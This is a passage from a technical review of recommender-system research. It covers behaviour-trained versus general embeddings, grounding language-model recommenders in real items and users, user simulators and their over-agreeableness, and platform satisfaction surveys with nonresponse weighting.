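These effects are large for established platforms, and they are strong evidence that the mismatch matters outside the laboratory. But they are effects on revenue, sales and clicks, not on satisfaction. A purchase is better evidence of what someone wants than a click, because it costs money, but people also buy things on impulse and regret it. The papers report no customer surveys or figures for returned goods. Advertising revenue reflects users' preferences even less directly, because it depends on what advertisers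 pay.

One result suggests a benefit for users. In one of QARM's shopping tests, sales value rose 8.0% for the least-bought group of products, compared with 1.6% overall, and the system showed rare products more often and popular ones less. That could help people with unusual tastes, such as the niche enthusiasts in the model of Besbes and colleagues. It could equally mean that the platform has become better at selling obscure products to people who don't need them, and we can't tell which from sales figures.

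### The case for general models

Several studies have found that general perception models work well in recommenders without learning from behaviour. Yi, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Large Multi-modal Encoders for Recommendation*, put CLIP and a similar model, VLMo, into five recommenders and tested them on three sets of Amazon data. They report significant improvements in 79% of 120 comparisons, although their published results show 83 improvements (69%). One recommender, LATTICE, got worse with both models on every measure. It links items with similar content, and the researchers suspect that the new embeddings made too many items look related.

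These results don't contradict Kuaishou's. The tests compared the new models with older general ones that processed images and text separately, not with models retrained on behaviour, so they show that a better general model beats a worse one. Further training on Amazon's product images and text helped in 70% of cases, but it too taught the models only to match pictures with words.

Some older general embeddings were so poor that removing them did no harm. *AlignRec* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) removed the standard image embeddings from three recommenders for baby products. Two performed about as well as before, and the third found 9% more of the items that users later chose. *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?* (2025) likewise found that most recommenders it tested did about as well without image embeddings, and that the performance of two classic ones changed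 surprisingly little when meaningless numbers replaced both images and text.

Other studies found more value in content. *Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?* (2025) replaced image embeddings with random noise and concluded that recommenders benefit from the real content. According to *Does Multimodality Improve Recommender Systems as Expected?* (2025), the gains are often modest and are largest where there is little behaviour data. Text matters more in shopping, and images matter more in short video. A test on product data is therefore weak evidence about a video platform, and an average over well-known products can hide a large benefit for new ones.

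Methods that change how a general model describes an item pose a more direct challenge. *VLM4Rec* (Valencia, Barlas and colleagues, 2026) used a general vision-language model to describe photos of clothing, shoes and jewellery, including their colour, style, material and suitable occasions. A general text model then turned each description into an embedding. The recommender averaged the embeddings of a user's last ten items and looked for other items closest to that average, so no part of it was trained on behaviour.

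| Source of the embedding | Share of later items found in the top ten | Users with at least one found |
|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions of the photos | 35.4% | 37.0% |
| Product titles | 22.8% | 32.0% |
| Photos alone | 10.5% | 15.7% |

Photo embeddings alone did worst, which fits the problem with look-alikes. Descriptions alone did best, and adding photo embeddings to them worsened the results. This suggests that the general model already contained much of the useful information, and that asking about style and occasion brought that information out.

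The advantage of descriptions over titles is probably exaggerated. The researchers described only 4,708 of the 38,493 products and tested on 2,914 users who had chosen some of those described. Dividing the second column by the third shows that, among users with at least one success, descriptions found 96% of the later items on average and titles only 71%. This suggests that the comparison was not on an equal footing, although the researchers say it was. The difference would arise if the test for descriptions counted only products that had one, which would also leave far fewer wrong products to choose from. The gap in the last column is much smaller, but it may still overstate the advantage of descriptions.

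Research on text alone is divided too. *Do We Really Need Specialization?* (Attimonelli, De Bellis et al., 2025) questions whether text embeddings need specialised training at all. But *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?* (2026) found that language models recommended poorly from text alone, and that adding embeddings learned from behaviour closed the gap with conventional recommenders. *LLM2Rec* (2025) trained a language model's embeddings on behaviour and found that they also improved recommendations on datasets not used in training, which suggests that what a model learns from behaviour can apply to new products.

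Much of this dispute arises because studies compare different things. A good general model can beat an old one, and a good description can beat a short title, but training on behaviour can still improve on both. The most useful missing experiment would compare detailed descriptions with behaviour-trained embeddings on the same products and users, and score the recommendations by users' opinions of them as well as by clicks.

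### What clicks teach a perception model

Yi, Yang and colleagues tried to measure how much of Taobao's click data relates to content. They scored each product by its similarity to products the user had clicked before, and tested how well this predicted the next click. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, content similarity scored just 0.541. Their perception model had already learned from what people bought after a search, so it was more specialized than a general one.

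People click for many reasons that a photo or title can't explain, such as comparing prices, tapping by accident or choosing whatever is at the top of the screen. They also skip products because they have just looked at very similar ones and are tired of them. A model that treats all of this as information about content learns false links between an item's content and its appeal. These errors affect other items too, because a perception model uses the same parameters for every item. An accidental click on one suitcase therefore slightly changes the embeddings of other suitcases. If each item had its own embedding, looked up by ID number, the click would mostly affect that suitcase alone.

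This may explain why training the perception model together with the ranking model made Taobao's predictions slightly worse. Retraining on pairs with many shared clicks brought no noticeable gain either, although it had helped Yao and colleagues a great deal on the same platform. Yao and colleagues retrained a general model to help with new products, while Yi, Yang and colleagues started with a model already trained on shopping data and a ranking model that had learned which products attracted the same users.

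They solved this by selecting the clicks that content can explain. They trained a second model to score how strongly the content of one product predicts a click on another. They then picked out cases where the perception model rated two products about equally similar to a third, or rated the wrong one as more similar, but the second model scored one clearly higher. For one suitcase, size mattered more than the grooves on its surface. Human judges agreed with the second model's choice in 85% of the cases where it was confident, but only 42% of the others. Retraining on 30 million confident cases raised the click rate on Taobao's adverts by 1.5% and revenue per thousand views by 0.5%.

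Both this method and Kuaishou's filter remove clicks that have little to do with content, such as accidental clicks and clicks that coincide only because the items are popular, but they don't remove clicks that content explains and people regret. If many users click on one video with a shocked face in its thumbnail and then on another, the pair reflects a real connection between the videos. A perception model trained on it learns that shocked faces belong together, and the recommender offers more of them to anyone who has clicked on one. The human judges at Taobao could not have caught this, because they judged which product a shopper would be more likely to click, not which one the shopper would be glad to own.

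Retraining on clicks therefore fixes the mismatch between embeddings and behaviour, but it also builds in the flaws that make clicks a poor measure of preference. A general model confuses toothpaste with ointment, but it has not learned which images people find hard to resist. A retrained model has, and its embeddings bring that information into every system that uses them. Changing the weights in a value formula will not remove it. The contrastive loss would work just as well on pairs of videos that the same person had said were worth their time, but a platform has far fewer of those answers than clicks.

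## What data ties a language-model recommender to real items and real users?

A language model can recommend items without item embeddings or codes. For example, given a list of films someone has watched, it can write the title of another. But a general-purpose model used this way tends to name items that aren't in the catalogue and to base its recommendations on a typical person rather than the actual user.

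*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) found that 4.1% of the films, 7.4% of the books and 13.1% of the local businesses in lists written by a language model were not in the catalogue. One invented restaurant was called "BistroChili's". The model, OPT-6.7B, is small and old, so newer models probably invent fewer items.

GPT-4o showed the second failure when it wrote profiles of users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, from their histories. It got the occupation wrong for 93% of them, the age for 74% and the gender for 25%. It called many of them film critics, an occupation the dataset doesn't include. It labelled 86% of the MovieLens users as men, but only 12% of the users in an Amazon book dataset. The book data has no true labels to check this against, but the contrast looks more like a stereotype about films and books than a judgement about individuals.

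Grounding data ties a model's outputs to items that exist and to what real users did or said. Correcting outputs that don't match real items requires different data from correcting outputs that don't match real users.

### Looking up real titles

The easiest way to deal with an invented title is to replace it with the closest real one. The result is certain to exist, but it may not suit the user, because the model may have spent all its reasoning on something the shop doesn't sell. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MGFRec*, let the model search the catalogue while it is still reasoning:

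1. A conventional recommender supplies 30 real items based on the user's history.
2. The agent reasons about the user's interests and writes a title.
3. A search compares the embedding of that title with the embedding of every item, and returns the ten closest real titles.
4. A second language model plays the user and comments on the title and the search results.
5. The agent revises its idea and searches again, up to six times in all, or gives a final title. The system then ranks the whole catalogue by closeness to that title.

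In one example, the agent guessed that a user liked Super Bowl videos. The simulated user asked for something more specific, so the agent searched for championship videos and found the right one.

The agent learns by reinforcement, with a reward of 1/log₂(1 + r), where r is the rank it gave to the next item in the user's real history. The reward is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. The agent makes six attempts for each user and learns from those that score above their average.

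On Amazon book data, the new method placed the right item in its top five in 4.68% of cases, compared with 4.30% for the best earlier method, which reasons without searching, and 0.95% for a conventional recommender. On films, the new method scored 3.01% and the best earlier method 2.84%, though the new method was slightly behind on the top ten. On CDs, the scores were 0.98% and 0.94%. If the test set was a tenth of the CD data, or about 1,340 interactions, that lead was less than one correct recommendation.

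Removing one part at a time showed how much each contributes on films:

| Version | Right item in the top five |
|---|---|
| Full system | 3.13% |
| Without the initial list | 2.93% |
| Without simulated feedback | 2.81% |
| Without repeated searches | 2.58% |

Repeated searching mattered most. The simulated feedback also helped, but it adds no new evidence about the user, because it comes from GPT-4.1 nano with a short prompt and the same history that the recommender already has. Cai and colleagues describe this simulated user as relatively simple and plan a more realistic one. *More Than a Score* (2026) applies a similar idea to semantic IDs, using a simulated user's written comments to revise the recommender's first suggestions.

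### Teaching a language model the item codes

A language model can also write an item's semantic ID directly, with no title search. But these codes are new words that mean nothing to a pretrained model, as *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) points out. The training exercises in *Reasoning over Semantic IDs Enhances Generative Recommendation* (2026) therefore include translating titles into codes and back, and reading user histories that mix codes with ordinary sentences.

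Kuaishou did this on a much larger scale for a public contest, which its OneRec team describes in *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026). The 1,206 teams started from a base model, OneReason, that already connected codes, behaviour and language. Each item's ID has a marker for its type (video, product, advert or live stream) and three codes, each with 8,192 possible values. The base model learned from exercises at four levels:

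| Level | Typical exercise |
|---|---|
| Parts of an ID | Describe what items with the same first two codes have in common |
| Whole items | Write a description from the ID, or the ID from a description |
| Relations | Explain why people move from one item to another, such as from a video to a product they then search for |
| Users | Continue a history that mixes IDs with written descriptions |

The first stage of training updated only the embeddings of the new codes, using 110 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The second trained the whole model on 449 billion tokens, and the third used 19 billion more to train it to handle longer histories.

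Item descriptions can be too detailed to make good training data. According to the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), the three codes that represent an item can't hold every detail, so a model trained to produce a very detailed description from them learns to invent details. The engineers therefore replaced exact prices with price bands and shortened "pink top with a brown skirt" to "top with a skirt".

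The exercises helped, but the model still links IDs to items unreliably. In tests on a small version of the model, adding the exercises on parts of IDs raised the chance of finding a product from its description within 64 guesses from 2.4% to 5.8%. The model can also generate IDs that match no item, because Kuaishou's 17.7 million short videos use only 10.3 million of about 550 billion possible IDs.

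The base model learns about users almost entirely from their behaviour. The contest supplied records of 500,000 anonymised users and counted a recommendation as correct if it matched a product click, an unusually long viewing, a response to an advert such as a payment, or a first tip to a live streamer. A language model wrote many of the explanations of why people moved between items, so these are plausible guesses rather than reasons users gave. The runner-up team found that some of the reasoning texts supplied for training cited searches that did not appear in the user's history. The winning team kept only the reasoning that had led its model to the right item, which selects for reasons that predict behaviour but may not be the user's own.

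### Evidence about one particular user

Platforms and researchers can learn about a particular user from four main sources.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction logs | What someone did, in detail and over years | Why they did it and whether they were glad |
| Reviews and comments | Reasons, dislikes and lasting facts such as a diet | People who don't write, and items they never tried |
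| Dialogue | What someone needs now and how they react to a suggestion | Habits and tastes that don't come up |
| Recorded sessions | What was on the screen, what the person did and the reason they gave | How people behave when nobody is recording |

Reviews matter most for the second failure because they can correct a wrong inference from behaviour. *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps disliking horror films. A recommender that uses only the dislikes may drop the whole genre. But the user writes in comments that they dislike jump scares and prefer psychological horror, so they might still enjoy many horror films. In another example, a customer buys a product many times but writes that it is slightly too sweet. The purchases alone would look like complete approval.

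The researchers sort such comments into things a user likes, things to avoid, facts about the user and overall judgements of an item. They also propose new ways to score a recommender, including a "dislike avoidance rate", the share of its recommendations without any feature the user has said they dislike. If a user dislikes jump scares and two of ten recommended films contain them, the rate is 80%. Ten dull films without jump scares would score 100%, so the researchers also propose a measure that rewards recommending things the user wants. Their position paper makes a good case for using comments, but it includes no experiments to measure how much they help.

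A language model that summarises a user's reviews can still describe a typical person rather than that user. *EviSnap* (2026) guards against this by requiring its model to extract six to ten short likes and dislikes from the reviews and copy a sentence word for word to support each one. A program can check that the sentence appears in the reviews, but not that it supports the like or dislike. *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (2026) also treats a user's past items, star ratings and review texts as the evidence for a recommendation, but its correct answer is still the next item in the user's history.

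Dialogue can reveal dissatisfaction that users' behaviour doesn't show. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), 897 paid participants held 4,146 conversations with a shopping assistant and rated each turn afterwards. About a fifth of the conversations were with an assistant that the researchers had designed to be confusing and unhelpful. Its users were much more often frustrated (0.16 against 0.06) and less often satisfied (0.23 against 0.38), yet they accepted its recommendations at a rate only 10.8% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Acceptance was therefore a poor guide to how participants felt, though they weren't spending their own money and some may have accepted an item just to finish the task.

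OPeRA, a dataset of recorded shopping sessions, combines web pages, clicks, a survey about each shopper and the shoppers' own explanations of their decisions. It therefore includes what shoppers saw but passed over, which a purchase history leaves out. The explanations are self-reported, and shoppers may tidy them up for a researcher.

The richest data is also the hardest to collect with consent and without exposing users' identities. The participants in ConvApparel signed consent forms and received a wage, a process that can't feasibly be scaled from hundreds of people to hundreds of millions. Logs are far larger, and companies usually remove names before sharing them. But Kuaishou's records contain an average of 1,466 time-stamped interactions per user, and someone who already knew a few of those interactions might be able to identify the user.

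User histories can also reveal facts that a company has removed. On MovieLens, one method of matching users to likely descriptions guessed their age correctly in 72% of cases and their occupation in 67%. The method was far more accurate than GPT-4o's profiles, so the typical-person failure depends partly on the method used. The result also means that better grounding can reduce privacy.

People write reviews for a particular purpose, even when the reviews are public. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a vegetarian's restaurant review should also influence recommendations for groceries and recipes. Many vegetarians would welcome that, but someone who mentions an illness in a book review may not want a shop to act on it. Asking users before carrying such a fact from one service to another would respect both preferences.

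### Building a simulated user

Studying real people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly rely on user simulators. Lin and colleagues suggest comparing simulators by how closely they match real behaviour, how easily researchers can control them, whether they give reasons as well as actions, and how well calibrated those actions are.

*AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a persona, which includes a person's age, occupation and personality, and adds habits calculated from that person's ratings. For example, someone whose average rating is at least 4.5 out of 5 is "not picky", and someone whose average is below 3.5 is "extremely picky". Other habits describe how much the person rates, how far their ratings differ from everyone else's and how many genres they try. The simulated user's memory begins with sentences about past ratings, such as "I liked" a certain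 film, and grows as the simulated user browses.

The model then learns how a shop works by training to predict the page that follows each action. For each step of a real session, it also generates an explanation of why the person's choice was better than three actions they didn't take, based on where those actions would have led. It trains on both the explanation and the choice.

This worked much better than a prompt alone at predicting the next action of real shoppers in OPeRA:

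| Simulator | Exact next action | How the session ends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a persona | 21.5% | 47.5 |
| GPT-4.1 without a persona | 22.1% | 58.5 |
| SimUSER, an earlier simulator | 24.2% | 59.6 |
| AlignUSER | 51.5% | 78.1 |

The last column is an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Giving GPT-4.1 a persona didn't help, and made its predictions of endings worse. A description of a person is evidently not enough to make a general model behave like that person. AlignUSER's purchase rate was within 2.5 percentage points of the real rate, compared with 9.9 for SimUSER.

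Other results are less convincing. AlignUSER scored 4.2 to 4.5 out of 5 for resembling a human, but the judge was GPT-4o. In another test, the simulated users had to pick out items that their real counterparts had interacted with. When two of every 20 items met that criterion, they classified 71% of the MovieLens items correctly, whereas rejecting every item would have scored 90%.

Simulators are also too agreeable. According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), they accept most suggestions whatever preferences they are given, while real users reject nearly half. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people playing assigned roles and found the simulators excessively cooperative.

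*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used real decisions instead of assigned roles. It drew on 2,790 sales chats between a language model and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator each real conversation up to a certain point and asked it for the customer's next message. A language model then labelled the real and simulated messages. For customers who eventually paid, the two sets of labels matched closely. For those who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages showed the customer considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones.

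Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced the average error to a fifth, but the simulated buyers then became too reluctant, and the difference between the groups hardly changed. Sales chats differ from feeds, and this simulator had only basic facts about each customer. But a shopping agent trained on such simulated customers would learn to overestimate how well pressure works.

Training simulators on real conversations seems to help. In ConvApparel, every simulator fell short of realistic behaviour, but those that used recorded conversations reacted more realistically than a prompted one to an assistant unlike any they had learned from. This test is useful because simulators are mainly meant to predict reactions to a system that nobody has used yet.

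### Can a simulator fitted to clicks stand in for preference?

AlignUSER's training treats whatever the person did as better than the alternatives. If a shopper bought something on impulse and regretted it, the model still writes a justification for the purchase and learns from it. The method therefore makes revealed preferences sound like considered reasons.

Bougie and colleagues tested their simulator on 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform, and its results matched the real ones better than those of earlier simulators. But this check has the same limit, because it measured the number of pages people visited, which in the two-selves model also rises when content is merely hard to stop browsing. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), which gives simulated users a daily-life context, goes a little further by comparing its results with human judgements as well as with A/B tests.

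Some simulators seem to treat longer browsing as satisfaction in itself. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, changed simulated users from inactive to highly active while keeping their tastes the same. They also varied how many of the 20 recommended films came from the top of a recommender's ranking and how many from the bottom. These are the satisfaction scores from one widely used simulator, Agent4Rec:

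| Top-ranked films in the list | Inactive user | Highly active user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 3.18 | 7.44 |
| 5 of 20 | 3.15 | 6.99 |
| 2 of 20 | 3.06 | 6.51 |

Making the simulated user more active added at least 3.4 points, while filling most of the list with bad matches removed less than 1. A company that compared two recommenders this way could pick the worse one because it was tested on more active simulated users.

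Real users show the opposite pattern. On MovieLens, more active users gave lower average ratings (rank correlation −0.37), although the relationship was very weak for CDs (−0.07). Active users aren't necessarily stricter, since someone who has rated hundreds of films has had to go beyond their favourites. But nothing in the data suggests that browsing a lot makes people enjoy bad matches more.

Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each simulated user a standard for judging pages, based on how often the person's favourite categories appear in their history. The simulated user leaves after two poor pages in a row. This stops activity from overriding taste, but the standard still comes from past behaviour. If someone had spent years reading gossip and regretted it, their simulated user would still rate pages with too little gossip as poor.

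A simulator fitted to clicks can therefore stand in for clicks in situations similar to those it learned from, which helps in finding faults and comparing designs cheaply. Before it can stand in for preference, it must be checked separately against what people say about the same sessions. In ConvApparel, participants' ratings distinguished the good assistant from the bad one, but a simulator fitted only to acceptances would hardly have done so. *SimRec* (2026) takes a different step toward modeling preference. Its simulated user gives feedback on how well a recommendation fits the current need, and long-term preferences are kept separate. *RealWorldShop* (2026), which presents a benchmark for shopping agents, warns that its simulated shoppers can't fully replace studies of live users.

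### When a model's output becomes training data

Errors in profiles and recommendations may do lasting damage if they enter the next model's training data. Park and colleagues tested this with three systems that used language models to invent extra interactions, write profiles or make recommendations. They split real histories by date and divided the later part into five periods. In each period, each system recommended to each active user as many items as that user had really consumed, and the simulation recorded all of them as consumed. The system then trained on the enlarged record.

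Most errors persisted instead of growing. Occupation errors stayed above 93%, and the share of film raters labelled as men rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%. But the bias towards popular items kept increasing. The system that recommended directly also got worse, by up to 6%, at finding what MovieLens users had actually chosen. Its users separated into two groups whose embeddings moved further apart each round, although both groups liked much the same genres. A conventional recommender in the same loop showed little or none of this separation.

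The researchers suspected that the model was increasingly relying on its own earlier output. For 86–92% of users, the past item that received the most attention when the model made a recommendation was one it had added itself. When real choices replaced half of the added items, that share fell to 45–65%. But a model that simply gave the most attention to recent items, whoever had chosen them, would be expected to produce roughly the same result.

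Keeping half the new data human had a clearer effect on accuracy. The system's success at finding users' real choices rose by 24% over the five periods instead of falling. The other errors generally weakened but did not disappear. The experiment had no run with only human data, so it doesn't show how much harm the non-human half did, or how little human data would be enough.

The fully automated loop was a stress test, since no real audience consumes everything it is offered. On a working platform, people ignore or reject many bad recommendations, and those refusals help keep the data tied to real users. A recommender that trains on simulated users loses much of this protection, because simulated users seldom refuse. Engineers can limit the risk by labeling every generated profile, comment and interaction, so that they can later remove it or give it less weight than a human record.

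## How can a platform ask users what they want, and who answers?

Developers can check simulated users against real opinions only if a platform collects those opinions, usually through on-screen questions. Facebook was already using surveys by 2015 to check what likes and clicks reveal about viral posts (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*, 2015). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), an evidence review from a workshop attended by seven platforms, reports that five of them were surveying users about individual posts or videos.

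Users' answers can show that a platform has misjudged their interests. Meta reported in January 2026 that when its older rules for inferring interests from behaviour marked a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. But a badly designed survey can be as misleading as clicks.

### What each question measures

Companies have published results for four main questions about videos.

| Question | Company | What it measures |
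|---|---|---|
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Meta | Fit with the user's tastes |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | Meta | Value, looking back |
| "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Kuaishou | The experience of watching |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | Meta | What the user expects to do |

The question a company chooses to ask users affects which videos it counts as successes. Someone who uses a repair video to fix a tap may be satisfied and find it well worth their time, yet have no interest in plumbing and no plan to watch more. A person who watches gossip videos every evening may say the videos match their interests and plan to keep watching, but find them barely worth the time.

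Kuaishou used a questionnaire to learn how people experienced the current video, and argues in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that questions about interests pick up longer-term tastes instead. Meta wanted to learn those tastes, and found that they include a video's mood, sound and production style as well as its topic.

Small changes in wording can also change the answers. Platform staff at the workshop had often found that asking whether a post makes you angry gets very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Some companies try out wordings until the answers correlate with a measure of quality they already use. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. A company could use the same method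 to find a harmless-sounding question whose answers justify a decision it has already made.

Answer scales are another problem. Workshop participants said that when a scale has five points, nearly everyone picks one of the top two, and that "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate good videos from very good ones. YouTube once addressed this by offering one negative option, "not good", and four degrees of praise up to "absolutely outstanding". In 2021, YouTube wrote that it counts viewing as "valued watchtime" only when the viewer gives four or five stars. A stricter scale separates videos better at the top, but nobody can then compare satisfaction rates across platforms.

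Follow-up questions can recover some of the detail that a score leaves out. YouTube asks people why they gave a high or low rating. TikTok asks some users whether a video is suitable for the platform. Those who say no see a second screen with possible reasons, such as violence, sexual content, spam or being uninteresting.

### Which items to ask about, and when

A small fraction of users and items accounts for most engagement. A platform can avoid this imbalance in a survey by choosing at random which views to ask about. A video that nobody reacts to and a popular video then have the same chance of being rated.

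In Meta's surveys of its video feed, the question could follow any video, at any position in the feed, whether the person had watched, liked or skipped it. Kuaishou's questionnaire appears only after someone has watched a video for 7 seconds or reached its halfway point, because the engineers wanted answers based on a meaningful viewing experience.

That rule leaves out people who knew within two seconds that they didn't want the video. Suppose users skip 60 of every 100 videos almost at once, and would call 10% of the skipped videos and 70% of the other 40 satisfying. A survey with Kuaishou's trigger would show 70% satisfaction, while a survey covering all 100 would show 34%. People who skip a video can still judge whether the recommender should have shown it to them, which is what the recommender needs to learn, even though Kuaishou's engineers are right that nobody can judge the video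 itself after two seconds.

The trigger also allows responses from people who have seen very little of a video. Seven seconds is most of a ten-second clip but about 2% of a five-minute video, and people can answer while the video is still playing. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, quotes a YouTube director, Beaupré, on viewers who keep watching a video for a payoff that never comes. Such a viewer might well press "Satisfied" before realizing there is no payoff.

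Meta asks its question immediately after the video, next to a playable thumbnail, so that people don't have to rely on memory. In terms of the two-selves model, however, someone who is still hooked may answer for the impulsive self, and a delay gives the reflective self a chance to answer. Facebook's "worth your time" surveys took place largely outside the moment of reaction. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) said this gives a fuller picture of what people value. The drawback of waiting is that people forget individual videos quickly.

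Some platforms therefore ask users about a whole session when they start the next one. These surveys reach only people who come back, so they miss anyone the last session drove away for good. Meta has also asked people about their experiences over the previous seven days, including bullying, nudity and misinformation. POPROX, a news recommender that researchers run with unpaid volunteers, rotates its questions from week to week. According to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), this lets it ask about slow effects, such as whether the service helps readers develop new interests.

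The broader the question, the harder it is for a company to see the effect of changing its ranking. Facebook made a major change when it reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions", but the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5% in a 2018 test. An internal document from 2020 described such measures as often too noisy to guide everyday decisions.

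Kleinberg and colleagues suggest instead that a platform could ask people how long they want to spend and compare this with how long they do spend. In their model the difference is the impulsive overrun, p/(1 − p), so if people want to see two items per session and actually see five, the moreishness p is 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the difference, because it is also zero for someone who never opens the app.

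### Fewer than one view in 10,000

Questionnaires interrupt people, so platforms show them sparingly. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of the questionnaires they see. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers. At that rate, someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer at most about one questionnaire every three months.

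Each user gives far too few survey answers for a platform to learn their tastes from those answers alone, but the answers from all users are enough to estimate an average. A platform with a billion views a day could collect up to 100,000 answers, enough to estimate the satisfaction rate of the people who answer to within about 0.3 percentage points. More answers reduce this random error but not nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who don't.

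### Weighting the answers

Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. Of the heavy users, 20% answer, and 80% of those are satisfied. Of the light users, 5% answer, and 40% of those are satisfied.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Answers | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Satisfied answers | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Weight of each answer | 5 | 20 | |
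| Satisfied answers after weighting | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |

The raw satisfaction rate is 180 out of 250, or 72%. This is too high because heavy users gave four-fifths of the answers but make up half the people asked. Propensity weighting corrects this by weighting each answer by 1 divided by the probability that this kind of user answers. A heavy user's answer counts as 1/0.20 = 5 people and a light user's as 1/0.05 = 20. The corrected rate is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%.

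In practice the platform has to estimate these probabilities. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok trains a separate model to predict whether a given user will answer a given survey after a given video. One of its most useful inputs is how many surveys the user has answered before. The corrected rate is then

corrected rate = Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (1 / pᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if answer i reports a problem and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the predicted chance of getting that answer, and both sums cover everyone who answered.

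Weighting answers to correct for who responds can change how much a new system appears to help. In a TikTok A/B test, the share of answers that called a video sexual fell by 1.44% before weighting and 3.9% after. If the weights are right, users who were less likely to answer benefited more. The researchers used the same model of who answers to train the new system and to score it, so an error in that model could affect both the system and its score.

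The formula also counts every view equally, so people who watch more count more. If a platform picks views at random, someone who watches 200 videos a day gets asked 20 times as often as someone who watches 10, and dividing by the chance of answering doesn't change that. To count every user equally, the platform must also correct for how often it asked each one.

### The people who never answer

Propensity weighting assumes that within each group, people who answer are like those who don't. In the example, the 50 light users who answered have to represent the 950 who didn't. Suppose instead that satisfied light users answer 10% of the time and dissatisfied ones 3.75%. If 200 of the 1,000 are satisfied, the platform gets 20 satisfied answers and 30 dissatisfied ones, the same as before. The weighted estimate is still 60%, but the true satisfaction rate is (800 + 200)/2,000, or 50%, and the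 platform couldn't detect the error from its data.

Weighting also can't help when the chance of an answer is zero. Kuaishou gets no answers about videos that people skip at once, so it has none to weight. When the chance is tiny, one answer may have to stand for thousands of people, which makes the result unstable, and companies usually limit such extreme weights.

Tests of the method have the same problem. Among the quarter of TikTok users least likely to answer, weighting raised the model's chance of ranking a disliked video above another one from 71% to 86%, but Yu and colleagues could test only on people in that quarter who did answer. They also acknowledge that some users may answer at random, which weighting doesn't fix.

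*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), a study of customer service rather than recommendation, used a model to predict satisfaction from session transcripts, whether or not the customer had returned a survey. The 537 sessions with a survey had an average predicted score of 3.62, while the 8,343 without one averaged 2.91. Relying on the surveys alone would have overstated average satisfaction by about 0.67 points. The researchers could check the model only against customers who gave ratings, and people with a billing problem may behave differently from people watching videos. Still, a gap this size suggests that platforms shouldn't treat a missing response as neutral.

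Statisticians have methods for cases where people's answers affect whether they respond. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) estimates the correlation between people's answers and their willingness to respond, then adjusts the results. In an American election survey, this adjustment changed the figures for life satisfaction far more than those for another question. The paper presents this as an illustration of how sensitive such figures are, not as a definitive correction, but it gives platforms a reason to worry about questions on satisfaction in particular.

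Paying people to answer surveys should bring in some who otherwise wouldn't respond. POPROX's researchers are considering incentives because so few of their readers complete surveys. A platform could learn a lot by offering a reward to a random group of users and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

A standing panel, whose members answer surveys repeatedly, also loses people. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) found that members who hadn't enjoyed some of the previous survey had a 20% chance of not responding, compared with 15% for the others. The chance of not responding was 21% for the least conscientious members and 15% for the most conscientious. Over time, conscientious people who enjoy surveys make up a growing share of such a panel.

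YouTube also uses external evaluators to judge how an average viewer might perceive a video. This largely avoids nonresponse, but the evaluators can't say what a particular user wants.

### A question chosen to predict return

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) wanted a question about a single video whose answer would predict whether the user comes back the next day. They asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the video they had just watched, whereas existing questions ask about the video itself.

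In December 2024 and January 2025, they ran this survey and two others separately in a video feed in 18 countries. They collected 63,708 answers about returning, 58,872 about matching interests and 76,263 about whether the video was worth the user's time. They weighted the answers by age, region, activity and time on the platform. After weighting, differences on these characteristics were below 0.1 standard deviations, but there could still be differences in characteristics they didn't measure.

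Users' answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with their answers about time well spent and at 0.58 with those about interests, but which correlation was stronger depended on the topic. For motivation, learning and do-it-yourself videos, answers about returning correlated more strongly with time well spent (0.69) than with interests (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, they correlated more strongly with interests (0.65) than with time well spent (0.51).

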